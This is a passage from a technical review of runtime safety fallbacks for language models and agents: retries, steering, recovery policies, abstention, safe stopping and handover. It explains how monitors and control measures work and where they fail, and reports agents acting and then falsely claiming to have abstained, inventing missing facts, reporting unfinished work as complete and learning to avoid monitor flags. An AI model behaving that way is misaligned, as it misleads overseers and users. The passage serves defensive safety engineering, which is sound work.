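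A designer can estimate the right cap from a pilot. Iyengar's method typically takes 8 to 64 labelled samples for each of a set of tasks, estimates how difficulty and the checker's errors vary, and predicts the success rate of each possible setup. On new tasks, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best setup in hindsight. These were mathematics, science and programming tasks on which failure is common. A pilot of this size would probably contain no examples of a harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

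The cap also has to count every try at the same request, including those the user starts. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each harmful prompt. The reset-trained Llama model gave an unsafe answer 2.8% of the time on a single try, but over ten tries it gave at least one unsafe answer to 16% of the prompts. Without reset training, the figure over ten tries was 66%. A cap of three offers little protection if the user can press "regenerate" ten times, or if an agent gets three new tries whenever it proposes the same command again.

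## Steering the continuation and training a recovery policy

Each retry discards text and gives the monitor another chance to miss a bad draft. A system can instead keep what the model has written and correct what comes next. For text, it can alter the model's hidden states or token probabilities for a limited number of tokens. For an agent, it can replace the next action with one from a recovery policy, which is trained to return the agent to a safe state.

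Steering a hidden state usually means adding a vector to it. If h is the hidden state at some layer, the system replaces it with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is a direction associated with the desired behaviour and α sets the strength. Researchers often find v by subtracting the average hidden state of bad examples from the average of good ones. The designer also has to choose the layer, the tokens to change and when to stop. A weak change may do nothing, and a strong one can make the text incoherent.

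Steering token probabilities comes later in the computation. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. The software can therefore favour or suppress particular words without changing the hidden states.

### How SingProbe-Med corrects a medical answer

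SingProbe-Med, the medical system introduced earlier, steers token probabilities. Its four signals are eligibility E, global risk G, future risk F and error boundary B. The system steers the next token if

E ≥ γ_E and [G ≥ γ_G or (G ≥ γ_C and (F ≥ γ_F or B ≥ γ_B))],

where each γ is a threshold and γ_C is the lower of the two for global risk. The Sing Team set the thresholds on separate development data. Requiring eligibility as well as global risk raised the monitor's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, because it removed false alarms on passages that make no clinical claim.

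The correction uses contrastive decoding, which compares the logits of two models. The Sing Team copied its medical model and trained a small addition to the copy's weights on bad medical answers, which taught the copy to favour their mistakes. These included wrong doses or instructions, treatments unsuitable for the condition, and advice unsafe for a particular group of patients, with extra examples from dermatology. After a flag, the system produces each token in four steps.

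1. The ordinary model and the error-trained copy both score the next token from the same text.
2. The system keeps only the k tokens that the ordinary model scores highest.
3. It gives each of these tokens a new logit.
4. It draws one token from the new distribution and adds it to both models' text.

The new logit for token v is

ℓ_new(v) = (1 + α) ℓ_model(v) − α ℓ_risk(v),

where ℓ_model comes from the ordinary model and ℓ_risk from the copy. All other tokens get a probability of zero. Without this restriction, the formula could promote a nonsensical word merely because the copy gives it a very low score. Adding the same token to both texts ensures that any difference in logits comes from the training on errors.

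Suppose the methotrexate answer has reached "once a". The ordinary model gives "day" a logit of 5.0 and "week" 4.5, so it chooses "day" over "week" 62% of the time. The copy gives them 7.0 and 3.5. With α = 2, the new logit for "day" is 3 × 5.0 − 2 × 7.0 = 1.0, and for "week" it is 3 × 4.5 − 2 × 3.5 = 6.5. The system then chooses "week" over "day" more than 99% of the time.

Steering makes an error less likely only if the copy prefers that error more strongly than the ordinary model does. If both preferred "day" by 0.5, the formula would change nothing, and if the copy preferred it by less, steering would make the mistake more likely. At α = 2, the copy's preference must be more than 1.5 times the ordinary model's to reverse the choice. Errors unlike those in the copy's training data may not meet this condition, which could be one reason three-quarters of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

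### What the correction achieved

The Sing Team compared each steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same question. Steering lasted until a release condition was met in one setting, and for at most 64 tokens in the other.

| Result | Until release (k = 50, α = 2) | At most 64 tokens (k = 100, α = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that became safe or uncertain | 25.0% | 24.3% |
| Wrong answers that became safe | 12.6% | 11.7% |
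| Safe answers spoiled, whole test set | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Safe answers spoiled, where the system acted | 6.8% | 9.3% |

The shorter window kept most of the repairs but spoiled more safe answers. That run also used a larger α and k, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of duration.

The break-even formula from the agent experiments, p > d / (r + d), applies here too. If spoiling a safe answer does as much harm as fully repairing a wrong one does good, steering until release pays off only when more than about 13% of answers are wrong. For the 64-token setting the figure is about 18%. A medical service with fewer wrong answers would need a stricter trigger, which would also miss more errors:

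| Limit on false alarms | Harmful answers caught | Precision in the test | Precision if 1 answer in 100 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.7% | 92.3% | 5% |
| 5% | 32.4% | 93.9% | 6% |
| 1% | 12.0% | 96.8% | 11% |

Precision was high in the test because, judging by the figures, about 70% of the answers were harmful. The last column applies the same error rates to a service where harm is rarer.

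In the 45% of cases where the first activation came after the error had become recognisable, steering could affect only the text that followed. A system could combine the two interventions by deleting the last sentence and steering while the model rewrites it.

Acting selectively also protected the model's other abilities. Steering every answer throughout lowered the score on competition mathematics from 66.7 to 60.0, and the share of conversations in which the model met every instruction from 59% to 52%. SingProbe-Med never activated on those tests. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, it activated in 4.7% of cases and the score rose slightly, from 88.8 to 90.1.

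Selective steering also saves time. The four signals add only an estimated 0.06 seconds to a request, and running the second copy for just the 64-token window would avoid most of the delay of running it throughout. The copy needs its own cached keys and values for the whole conversation, so in a live service it would have to process the existing text quickly when the monitor raised a flag.

### A direction that detects errors may not correct them

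SingProbe-Med uses separate components to detect and correct errors. A simpler design would reuse the probe for correction by pushing the model's hidden state along the direction defined by the probe's weights. Roy, Misra and colleagues tested this idea in *Detection Without Correction* (2026) on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, each of which answered 500 trivia questions. They found the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones and added it to the hidden state just before the first word of the answer. They tried six strengths, three along this direction and three against it, and none corrected a wrong answer on any model.

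The result is convincing for this exact method. Even the most accurate model got about 180 questions wrong, and steering corrected none of them, which puts the true correction rate below about 2% with 95% confidence. The result is weaker evidence against steering in general, because the probes were poor detectors, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and the researchers changed only one layer and one token position at a time. The test also counted only correct answers as successes. Moving a hidden state towards "truthful" can't supply a name the model never learned, but it might make the model admit that it doesn't know.

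The complete absence of corrections is also surprising, because even a change in a random direction corrected seven of 79 missed hazards in the medical triage experiment described earlier. The changes in the trivia experiment may have been too small to alter many answers.

Other studies also find a gap between detection and control. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measured the angle between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the one that best controls it. For output format, the angle was close to 0°, so one direction could do both. For making up facts about things that don't exist, it was about 83°. At that angle, a step along the detecting direction moves the model only about an eighth as far along the controlling one (cos 83° ≈ 0.12), and most of the step changes something else.

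*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used a probe that predicted how errors in a model's written reasoning would affect its behaviour. Across 11,556 generated texts, steering along a single direction worked no better than steering at random. Combining eight directions changed 14 of 57 examples of one behaviour type, while any single direction changed at most 5%.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions for each concept. The best detector was not the best steering direction in any of the models tested. Steering models towards "unknown" on factual questions turned many uncertain errors into abstentions but had much less effect on confident errors. Correct answers were protected when models were steered only if the probe fired, but this approach passed the paper's test in just one model family, Qwen.

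A designer should therefore choose a steering direction by its effect on finished answers. When the model lacks a fact, looking it up may help more than any change to the hidden states. Roy and colleagues suggest using the probe's early signal to trigger a search before the model starts writing.

### What a safety value function measures

The monitors discussed so far mostly forecast what will happen if nobody intervenes. A recovery policy needs to know how well things can still turn out if the system does its best from now on. Control engineers express this as a safety value function:

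V(z) = max over policies π of [min over times t of ℓ(s_t)].

Here z is the information the agent has, s_t is the state of the world at time t, and ℓ is the safety margin, which is negative in a failure. The minimum gives the lowest margin reached under a given policy, and the maximum selects the policy for which that lowest margin is highest. If V is negative, the system will fail whichever policy it follows, as *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains in a study of robot safety filters. The states where V is at least zero form the recoverable region of the best possible fallback.

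The value of a single action a, written Q(z, a), assumes that the system takes that action and then does its best. If s′ is the next state and z′ the information the agent then has,

Q(z, a) = min[ℓ(s′), V(z′)],

with an average over possible outcomes where the next state is uncertain.

Suppose a shopping agent has a $50 budget and a cart of items costing $40, $25, $20, $11 and $3, a total of $99. It can remove two items before checkout. Only the total at checkout counts, so the margin is $50 minus that total.

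| Item removed first | Total afterwards | Lowest possible total at checkout | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $59 | $34 | +16 |
| $25 | $74 | $34 | +16 |
| $20 | $79 | $39 | +11 |
| $11 | $88 | $48 | +2 |
| $3 | $96 | $56 | −6 |

Each of the five choices lowers the total but leaves it over budget. Only removing the $3 item makes overspending unavoidable, and a check of only the next total couldn't identify that mistake.

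Once Q is known, the system executes the agent's action if its Q-value is positive, and otherwise executes the action with the highest Q-value. Q therefore supplies both the monitor and the recovery policy.

Computing the value function exactly is practical only for small problems. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that the exact method doesn't scale beyond six continuous dimensions. Its experiments instead use reinforcement learning to approximate the value function and the fallback together, which gives up the formal guarantee.

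### ReGuard in simulated driving

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to language-model agents. Its system, ReGuard, is a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that reads a text description of the situation. Training makes its logits approximate Q, so each token's logit estimates how safe the future can be after that token.

1. ReGuard chooses an action, such as "steer left", and a simulator carries it out.
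2. The simulator returns the new safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.
3. Training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards the smaller of that margin and the estimated value of the best next action.
4. After many repetitions, information about a collision spreads back to the earlier choices that made it unavoidable.

The full update also discounts later steps slightly, because standard learning methods need this to converge. An action may take several tokens, but the margin changes only when the simulator executes the action. ReGuard chooses only among tokens that are plausible under the original model, because optimising safety over the whole vocabulary tends to produce gibberish. Training for the driving task took 66 hours on one graphics processor.

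In that task, a car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles, and the agent can steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows results when each policy controlled the car throughout.

| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the car's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained to match that policy's actions, from text | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
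| Trained on a language model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard came within eight percentage points of the policy that knew the exact position. It did much better than the policy trained on a language model's ratings, because the rating model was bad at judging an action's effects several steps later. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its result is a poor guide to what current models could do.

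Pandya and colleagues then let other language models drive the simulated cars, with a guardrail that intervened only when its monitor flagged an action. One monitor, modeled on the safety classifier Llama Guard, was trained to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. When the guardrail responded to this monitor's flags by ending the simulation, which isn't an option for a real car, the failure rate was the lowest of all, but the cars reached their goal no more often than without a guardrail.

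The researchers next paired this one-step monitor with the recovery policy that had succeeded in 81.9% of runs on its own. Success still barely improved, because the monitor flagged a collision only when it was one step away and already unavoidable. ReGuard's recovery policy was slightly weaker, but its monitor intervened early enough for the policy to work, and ReGuard had the highest success rate with all the driving models.

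### Where ReGuard falls short

ReGuard's monitor overestimated how well its recovery policy would work. It almost never rejected an action from which a safe recovery was possible, but it allowed 44% of the actions after which the policy would fail even if it took over.

The method risks this error because training repeatedly selects the action with the highest estimated value, which favours actions whose values are too high by chance. ReGuard uses a standard technique, double Q-learning, to reduce this bias, but a large error remained in the test. A designer could require a value well above zero before allowing an action, but this would lead to more interventions.

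In a second driving test, ReGuard gave written advice to a language model playing the driver. The success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, with advice given at 62% of steps. With a driver who listened only to urgent-sounding warnings, the success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so this experiment tested only whether ReGuard could persuade the driver to take it.

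The shopping test used only eight starting carts. The agent could remove at most five items and had to get the total below $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven carts, as did GPT-4o without special training, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded with five. If ReGuard and the Llama model were equally good, a difference at least this large in ReGuard's favour would occur about 28% of the time. A few lines of code could also solve the task by removing the five most expensive items. Where such a program exists, a designer should use it as the fallback.

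ReGuard needs a simulator that shows the consequences of each action. Driving simulators are common, but no simulator can reliably predict how a patient will respond to advice or what an unfamiliar script will do. The experiments also used small models and one fixed safety rule per task, and Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) builds a filter from logs of an agent's tool calls, without a simulator or training. It calculates the highest risk of irreversible harm that is consistent with those logs. This upper limit on risk holds, at a chosen level of confidence, for every agent that obeys the filter on a task of bounded length. Rare actions are difficult to handle because a few logged examples are consistent with a wide range of risks.

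### Using value functions to steer text

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) steers hidden states with a learned value function. A classifier for offensive language supplies the safety margin, and the value function, a small network, estimates the lowest margin the answer will reach if the model continues normally. The system intervenes only when this estimate falls below a threshold. It then samples small random changes to the hidden state and applies the one that gives the highest estimate.

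On prompts that would otherwise have produced offensive answers, the version trained by reinforcement learning made 54–85% of the answers inoffensive, depending on the model. Two earlier steering methods did so for 12–48%. Some of the new answers made little sense. For example, one of Llama's original answers described a sexual assault, and the new one was a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

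The same classifier defined the training target and graded the results, so the success rates may be too high. Choosing the change with the highest estimated value also favours changes whose value the network overestimates, much as releasing the lowest-scoring of many drafts favours drafts with scoring errors. The monitor caught 98% of offensive answers on the Llama model but also flagged 25% of inoffensive ones. If 14% of answers were offensive, as on one of the test sets, about 39% of its flags would be correct.

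Karnik and Bansal report an average of 7–10 tokens of warning, or at most 0.2 seconds at 50 tokens a second. Their detailed results give the position of the first flag, usually around the seventh to twelfth token of the answer, but don't show how long before the offensive words it came.

Unlike ReGuard's, their value function assumes that nobody intervenes. A low value means the answer is likely to go wrong, but it doesn't show whether a small change to the hidden state can still prevent that.

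A value function can also filter tokens directly. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) defines the value of a partial answer as the expected safety of the finished answer, and allows only tokens that keep this value at or above a limit c. The paper proves that filtering can't lower expected safety, because the value before each token is an average of the values after each possible next token, and removing the tokens with values below c can't lower that average.

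For example, suppose "day" has a 60% probability and a safety value of 0.05, while "week" has a 40% probability and a value of 0.98. The average is 0.42. With c = 0.9, only "week" remains and the value rises to 0.98. But the guarantee holds only if the values are correct. If the monitor wrongly gave "day" a value of 0.95, the filter would allow it.

### Teaching a model to correct flagged claims

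A recovery policy for text can also repair errors after the model has written them. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to respond to flags on its own factual claims. One probe finds the claims in an answer and another estimates whether each is false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim in a separate exchange, and writes the new text. During training, two further probes rewarded good retractions and corrections.

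With 32 attempts at each repair, the complete system reduced false claims by 58%. The researchers attribute 10 percentage points to the model making fewer errors in the first place and 13 to the repairs themselves. The largest part, 35 points, came from placing the repairs in the answer, which made the text that followed more accurate. Retries can have the opposite effect, because failed work left in context can encourage the same mistake. In rare cases, repeated repairs made the rest of the answer degenerate.

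The monitor caught 56% of the false claims in the final test. The model corrected 22% of those and retracted another 36%, but handled the remaining 42% badly. So even with a trained recovery policy, the model dealt properly with only about a third of all false claims.

Training a model on a monitor's scores can teach it to avoid flags without improving its answers. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues ran the probes that supplied the reward on a frozen copy of the original model. They found that the probes still worked on the trained model's own hidden states, so a live service needs to run only one model.

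### When to train the monitor and the recovery policy together

Training the monitor and the recovery policy together matters most when waiting too long can make recovery impossible. The latest safe moment to intervene then depends on the recovery policy, just as the latest safe moment to brake depends on a car's brakes. A monitor trained for one policy may therefore flag too late for a weaker one to recover.

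The driving experiment shows that the monitor must predict far enough ahead for its recovery policy to work, but it doesn't prove that both must come from a single training run. Pandya and colleagues did not pair the stronger recovery policy with a separate monitor trained to predict whether that policy would succeed, and such a monitor might have worked just as well. To build one, a designer would fix the recovery policy, start it from many different states, and record where it succeeded. The designer would then train the monitor on those outcomes and retrain it whenever the policy changed.

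This approach also addresses ReGuard's overconfidence, because the labels come from actual recoveries rather than from the model's estimate of the best possible one. Training both parts from one value function saves work, but if the function overrates an action, the monitor may allow it and the recovery policy may choose it. The designer should therefore measure how often recovery succeeds after real flags, even when the two parts were trained together.

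Separate training is enough when the fallback works from every state in which a flag can occur. Examples include deleting unread text and removing the most expensive items from a cart. Separate training can also be enough for factual corrections that a user will read before acting on the answer, since a correction one sentence later may still arrive in time.

Steering a medical answer falls between these cases. The system can hold back the text while it works, but it can't predict which errors steering can fix. SingProbe-Med's signals estimate medical risk, and most of the wrong answers it acted on stayed wrong. A designer could train another score to predict whether steering would help, using the pharmacist-checked continuations described earlier, with and without the intervention. The system would then steer only the answers it could probably repair and use a different intervention for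 the rest.

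## Abstaining and stopping a task

If retries and steering can't repair an answer, the system can withhold it. Researchers call this abstention, and it ranges from refusing outright to asking the user a question. An agent can also abstain by stopping partway through a task.

| Form | What the user receives | What remains undone |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | A statement that the system won't answer, sometimes with a reason | The whole request |
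| Partial or general answer | The part the system trusts, such as why methotrexate patients need blood tests | The part that raised the flag, such as the dose |
| Statement of uncertainty | An answer marked as doubtful, or "I don't know" | Checking the answer, or finding one |
| Clarifying question | A request for a missing fact, such as what the prescription label says | The answer, until the user replies |
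| Halt during a task | At best, a list of finished and unfinished steps | The remaining steps, and repairs to any half-finished one |

### When to withhold an answer

C. K. Chow, an early researcher on machine reading of characters, worked out in 1957 when a classifier should decline to answer. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention c. Answering then costs P(wrong) on average, so the system should abstain when P(wrong) is at least c. For a classifier that chooses among several labels, *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule as: abstain if

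max_z η_z(x) ≤ 1 − c,

where η_z(x) is the probability that label z is right for input x. Some errors are worse than others, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a version that allows for this: abstain when the expected loss from answering is at least c. The limit on retries in the section on backtracking is Chow's rule with c = 1 / (1 + h).

Suppose a system receives 100 questions in five groups of 20. Its chance of answering correctly is 95% in the first group and 90%, 80%, 70% and 50% in the next four. The penalty for abstaining is a quarter of the penalty for a wrong answer.

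| Answers only if the chance of being right is at least | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Total cost at c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 1 | 5% | 21 |
| 90% | 40% | 3 | 7.5% | 18 |
| 80% | 60% | 7 | 11.7% | 17 |
| 70% | 80% | 13 | 16.3% | 18 |
| 50% | 100% | 23 | 23% | 23 |

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage at every threshold. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area under this curve as the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Chow's rule selects the point on the curve with the lowest total loss, which here is at 60% coverage.

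To decide whether to abstain, the system only needs to know whether an answer's chance of being right is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the threshold is 80%, so an 88% chance and a 96% chance lead to the same decision. A monitor's calibration therefore matters most near the threshold.

Current models differ greatly in how they trade off risk and coverage. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones and scores abstentions as zero. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. The published figures imply that it answers about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 gets more right, 68%, but also gets 22% wrong, for a net score of 46. Fable would have the higher net benefit only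 if a wrong answer did less than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

### How well models abstain

Many questions have no definite answer because the user left something out. An owner might ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of this and other kinds. Larger models were barely better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than their ordinary counterparts, and often invented the missing fact after noting in their reasoning that it was missing. On MediQ, a set of medical questions, models almost never abstained when they should have.

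These models date from 2025 or earlier. The Omniscience scores suggest that some newer ones are much better at admitting when they don't know a fact, but that test doesn't cover questions with missing details. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often represent internally that a problem has no solution, yet answer it anyway. A probe on the hidden states could therefore trigger an abstention when the model would otherwise answer.

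Deciding whether to stop is harder for agents, because the reason to stop may appear only after several tool calls. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should complete one and abstain from the other. The best of 17 models handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs, while acting at random would succeed in at most 25%. The models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, have since been superseded, but the ways they failed are still useful to a designer.

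| What the agent did when it should have abstained | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Withheld the action and said so | 59.9% |
| Withheld the action without saying so | 17.8% |
| Carried on | 19.7% |
| Acted, then claimed to have abstained | 2.6% |

In one task, the user asked the agent to cancel a flight and book another under contradictory conditions. Seven models cancelled the flight before they detected the contradiction, which left the traveller without a flight. In 74% of the failures where the warning appeared during the task, a tool's output had already included it before the agent failed.

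In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) instructed 12 models to quit a task if they couldn't rule out harm. Average safety rose by 0.40 on a three-point scale, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. However, all 144 test tasks were designed to be ambiguous and risky, so the experiment couldn't measure how often such an agent would quit an ordinary task.

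*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested GPT-4o on tasks that included 24 safe ones the user had explicitly approved. The model completed 19 of these with no instruction about pausing, but only one when instructed to pause before risky actions. A check outside the model worked better. It blocks a tool call if a required input is missing, the agent can't confirm a fact it relies on, or the user hasn't approved the action. It then asks for the missing input, tries to confirm the fact, or passes the decision to a person. With this check, GPT-4o completed 22 of the 24 safe tasks, and the system blocked 90% of hazardous ones, up from 53% with no safeguard.

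### Helping within safety limits

A refusal is often less helpful than it could safely be. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe, teaches a model to choose among three responses. It answers harmless requests directly, gives general information where details would be dangerous, and otherwise declines with a reason and an alternative. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response by

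r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a fully detailed answer scores h = 1 and s = 0.2, a general one h = 0.6 and s = 1, and a bare refusal h = 0.1 and s = 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so training favours the general answer.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged 90% of answers safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training. Helpfulness differed more, with reviewers finding the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained one in 30%. The remaining unsafe answers also tended to be milder. On biology questions, 15% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried moderate or high risk, compared with 43% for the refusal-trained o3, though these models also differ in other ways.

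*ALTSTEER* (2026) has a similar aim. It keeps the refusal but steers the model, as it writes, towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

These methods suit information that is dangerous because it is accurate and detailed. When the monitor flags an answer as probably wrong, a more general version can repeat the error. For example, "Take methotrexate regularly, every day" contains no dose but is still dangerous. In that case, the system should keep only the parts that the monitor did not flag and run the shortened answer through the monitor again.

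### Stopping halfway through a migration

In the driving simulator, ending the run gave the lowest failure rate because nothing happened afterwards, but a real task has effects that remain after it stops. The EU's AI Act requires that people can bring high-risk systems "to a halt in a safe state", but *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify what counts as a safe state. Even an escalator can injure its riders by stopping suddenly, and operators have to shut down a process plant in a set sequence.

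Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's customer addresses to a new database table. Its plan has four steps.

1. Create the new, empty table.
2. Switch the shop's software to the new table.
3. Copy the old addresses into it.
4. Delete the old table.

After step 2, a monitor flags the copying script and the system halts the agent. No data is lost, but the shop can't find any existing customer's address, so it can't send their parcels. Customers start re-entering their addresses, which the software saves only in the new table, so the situation gets worse the longer the agent stays halted. After an hour, customers have re-entered 200 addresses, and neither table is complete.

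Restoring a snapshot from before the migration would bring back the old table but erase the 200 new addresses. A better repair is to block new entries briefly, copy the 200 addresses into the old table, and switch the software back. If someone can correct the script quickly, finishing step 3 would also work.

A different plan would have avoided the problem.

1. Create the new table.
2. Have the software save every new or changed address in both tables, while still reading from the old one.
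3. Copy the remaining addresses and check that the tables match.
4. Have the software read from the new table, while still saving to both.
5. After a week without problems, stop using the old table and delete it.

The system can now halt after any step without interrupting the shop, because the software always reads from a complete table. It can also halt safely in the middle of step 3, since nothing reads the new table yet. These points are predefined safe stopping states. Only the last step, step 5, destroys anything. Black-Box Simplex likewise always keeps a safe stopping condition reachable.

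### Checkpoints and compensating actions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the system's state. Restoring one undoes every later change to the files or tables it covers, including other people's changes, but it doesn't undo effects elsewhere. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains that the system needs a separate action to reverse each effect outside the checkpoint.

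These are called compensating actions. Database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the standard method, the saga, in 1987. A saga splits a long operation into short steps and pairs each with an action that makes up for it. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) apply the method to language-model agents in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*. If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but the car booking fails, their system responds in four steps.

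1. It retries the car booking if the error looks temporary.
2. It looks for another tool that could do the same job.
3. If both fail, it reads its log of completed calls and cancels the hotel, then the flight, using the confirmation numbers in the log.
4. It tells the agent what it has undone, so that the agent can plan again.

The order in step 3 matters because later actions often depend on earlier ones. In the migration, for example, the software has to stop using the new table before anyone deletes it.

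If the system finds no compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A safety fallback should instead treat a tool as irreversible until someone has shown how to undo it.

Some actions destroy the information needed to reverse them. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore requires each tool to prepare a way to undo its action. Before deleting a database, the tool saves a copy of its structure and contents, along with a script that can restore them. E-mails and payments have no such script, so their tools are labeled "unrecoverable". *CoAgent* delays these calls until no conflict with another agent could require an undo. A designer can similarly put irreversible actions at the end of a task, after every check that might stop the task.

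Few agents have any of this protection. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works.

### Making a stop take effect

An agent's actions may continue after it has been told to pause or stop. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five of them can pause for a person's approval before an action, but in all five the pause held back only that action. If the model had issued another command in the same step, the framework ran it during the pause, so a later rejection could not prevent it. Some actions also took effect after the framework had reported a cancellation or timeout.

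When Khan had real models run tasks on unmodified frameworks, actions that should have been blocked went ahead in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so the fault didn't appear. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. It blocked all the violations in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change.

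In the migration, halting the agent might leave its copying script running. If the system then began a rollback, the script and the rollback would both be changing the same tables. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes a safer sequence: stop all changes, hold or cancel queued operations, keep the checkpoint, report the current state, and wait for explicit confirmation before resuming. Reporting the state matters because someone else may have to finish the work. *EARS* (2026) requires an agent that abstains within a larger system to state why it stopped and what the coordinator can do next.

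### When a refusal does harm

The harm from abstaining depends on the request. If a chatbot withholds a paragraph about the history of methotrexate, the reader loses some information and a little time. But a patient might write, "I've taken my methotrexate every day this week and now my mouth is full of sores." The sores may be a sign of poisoning, and the patient needs medical help immediately. If the chatbot replies only that it can't give medical advice, the patient might decide to wait.

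The penalty for abstaining therefore depends on the question, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* writes it as c(x). In the earlier example with 100 questions, if c were raised to 0.6, it would be best to answer every question, including those in the group with a 50% error rate. But a wrong answer would also harm the patient far more than usual, so answering regardless of the risk isn't a good solution.

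The designer can instead reduce the harm of abstaining by improving the message the user receives. Doctors could approve in advance a fixed message that tells the patient to contact a poison centre or emergency department immediately. The system only has to recognise that the question may be urgent, and showing the message unnecessarily does little harm. The message can appear at once while a slower check reviews the rest of the answer.

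### Can abstention be the last resort?

Abstention can be the last resort if the answer to every question below is yes. Otherwise, the designer has to change the task, as in the second migration plan, or provide another fallback.

- **Time:** Will the user be no worse off if help comes only after the longest likely delay?
- **Stability:** Can everything the agent has changed stay as it is until someone responds?
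- **Stopping states:** Does every point where a flag can occur have a safe stopping state that the system can reach?
- **Reversal:** Has someone tested the compensating actions, and do irreversible steps come only after the last check?
- **Reach:** Does a stop also halt background processes, queued commands and other agents working on the task?
- **Independence:** Can the system stop, undo its changes and inform the user without relying on the model that raised the flag?
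- **Message:** Does the user learn what the system did, what it left undone and where to get help?
- **Frequency:** Can users tolerate the number of stops, including those caused by false alarms?

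## Handing over to another model and giving control back

When one model's answer isn't safe to release, another model may still be able to help. In a handover, the system passes the flagged request or task to a fallback model, which answers instead of the main model. The system also needs a rule for when the main model may take over again.

### Two ways a fallback model can be safer

A fallback model may be safer because it lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic, for example, sends flagged biology requests from its Fable 5 model to the weaker Opus 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Opus 5 can't give a malicious user as much help. Such a fallback doesn't have to behave better than the main model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, its automated tests found similarly low levels of misbehaviour, such as deception, in Opus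 4.8 and in the model underlying Fable 5.

A fallback can instead be safer because it behaves more reliably. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a version of this within a single model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained Astra to be able to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as high risk. The model keeps its capabilities but uses them more cautiously.

It is often hard to say which of two models behaves better. Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5.1, slightly worse overall than Opus 5. Mythos accepted unverifiable claims of authorization more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or report unfinished tasks as complete.

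The choice of fallback should depend on what the monitor flagged. A less capable model makes sense when the user might misuse a correct answer. For the methotrexate question, the danger is a wrong answer, and a weaker model may be more likely to write "once a day", so the fallback should be a model that is more accurate about drug doses.

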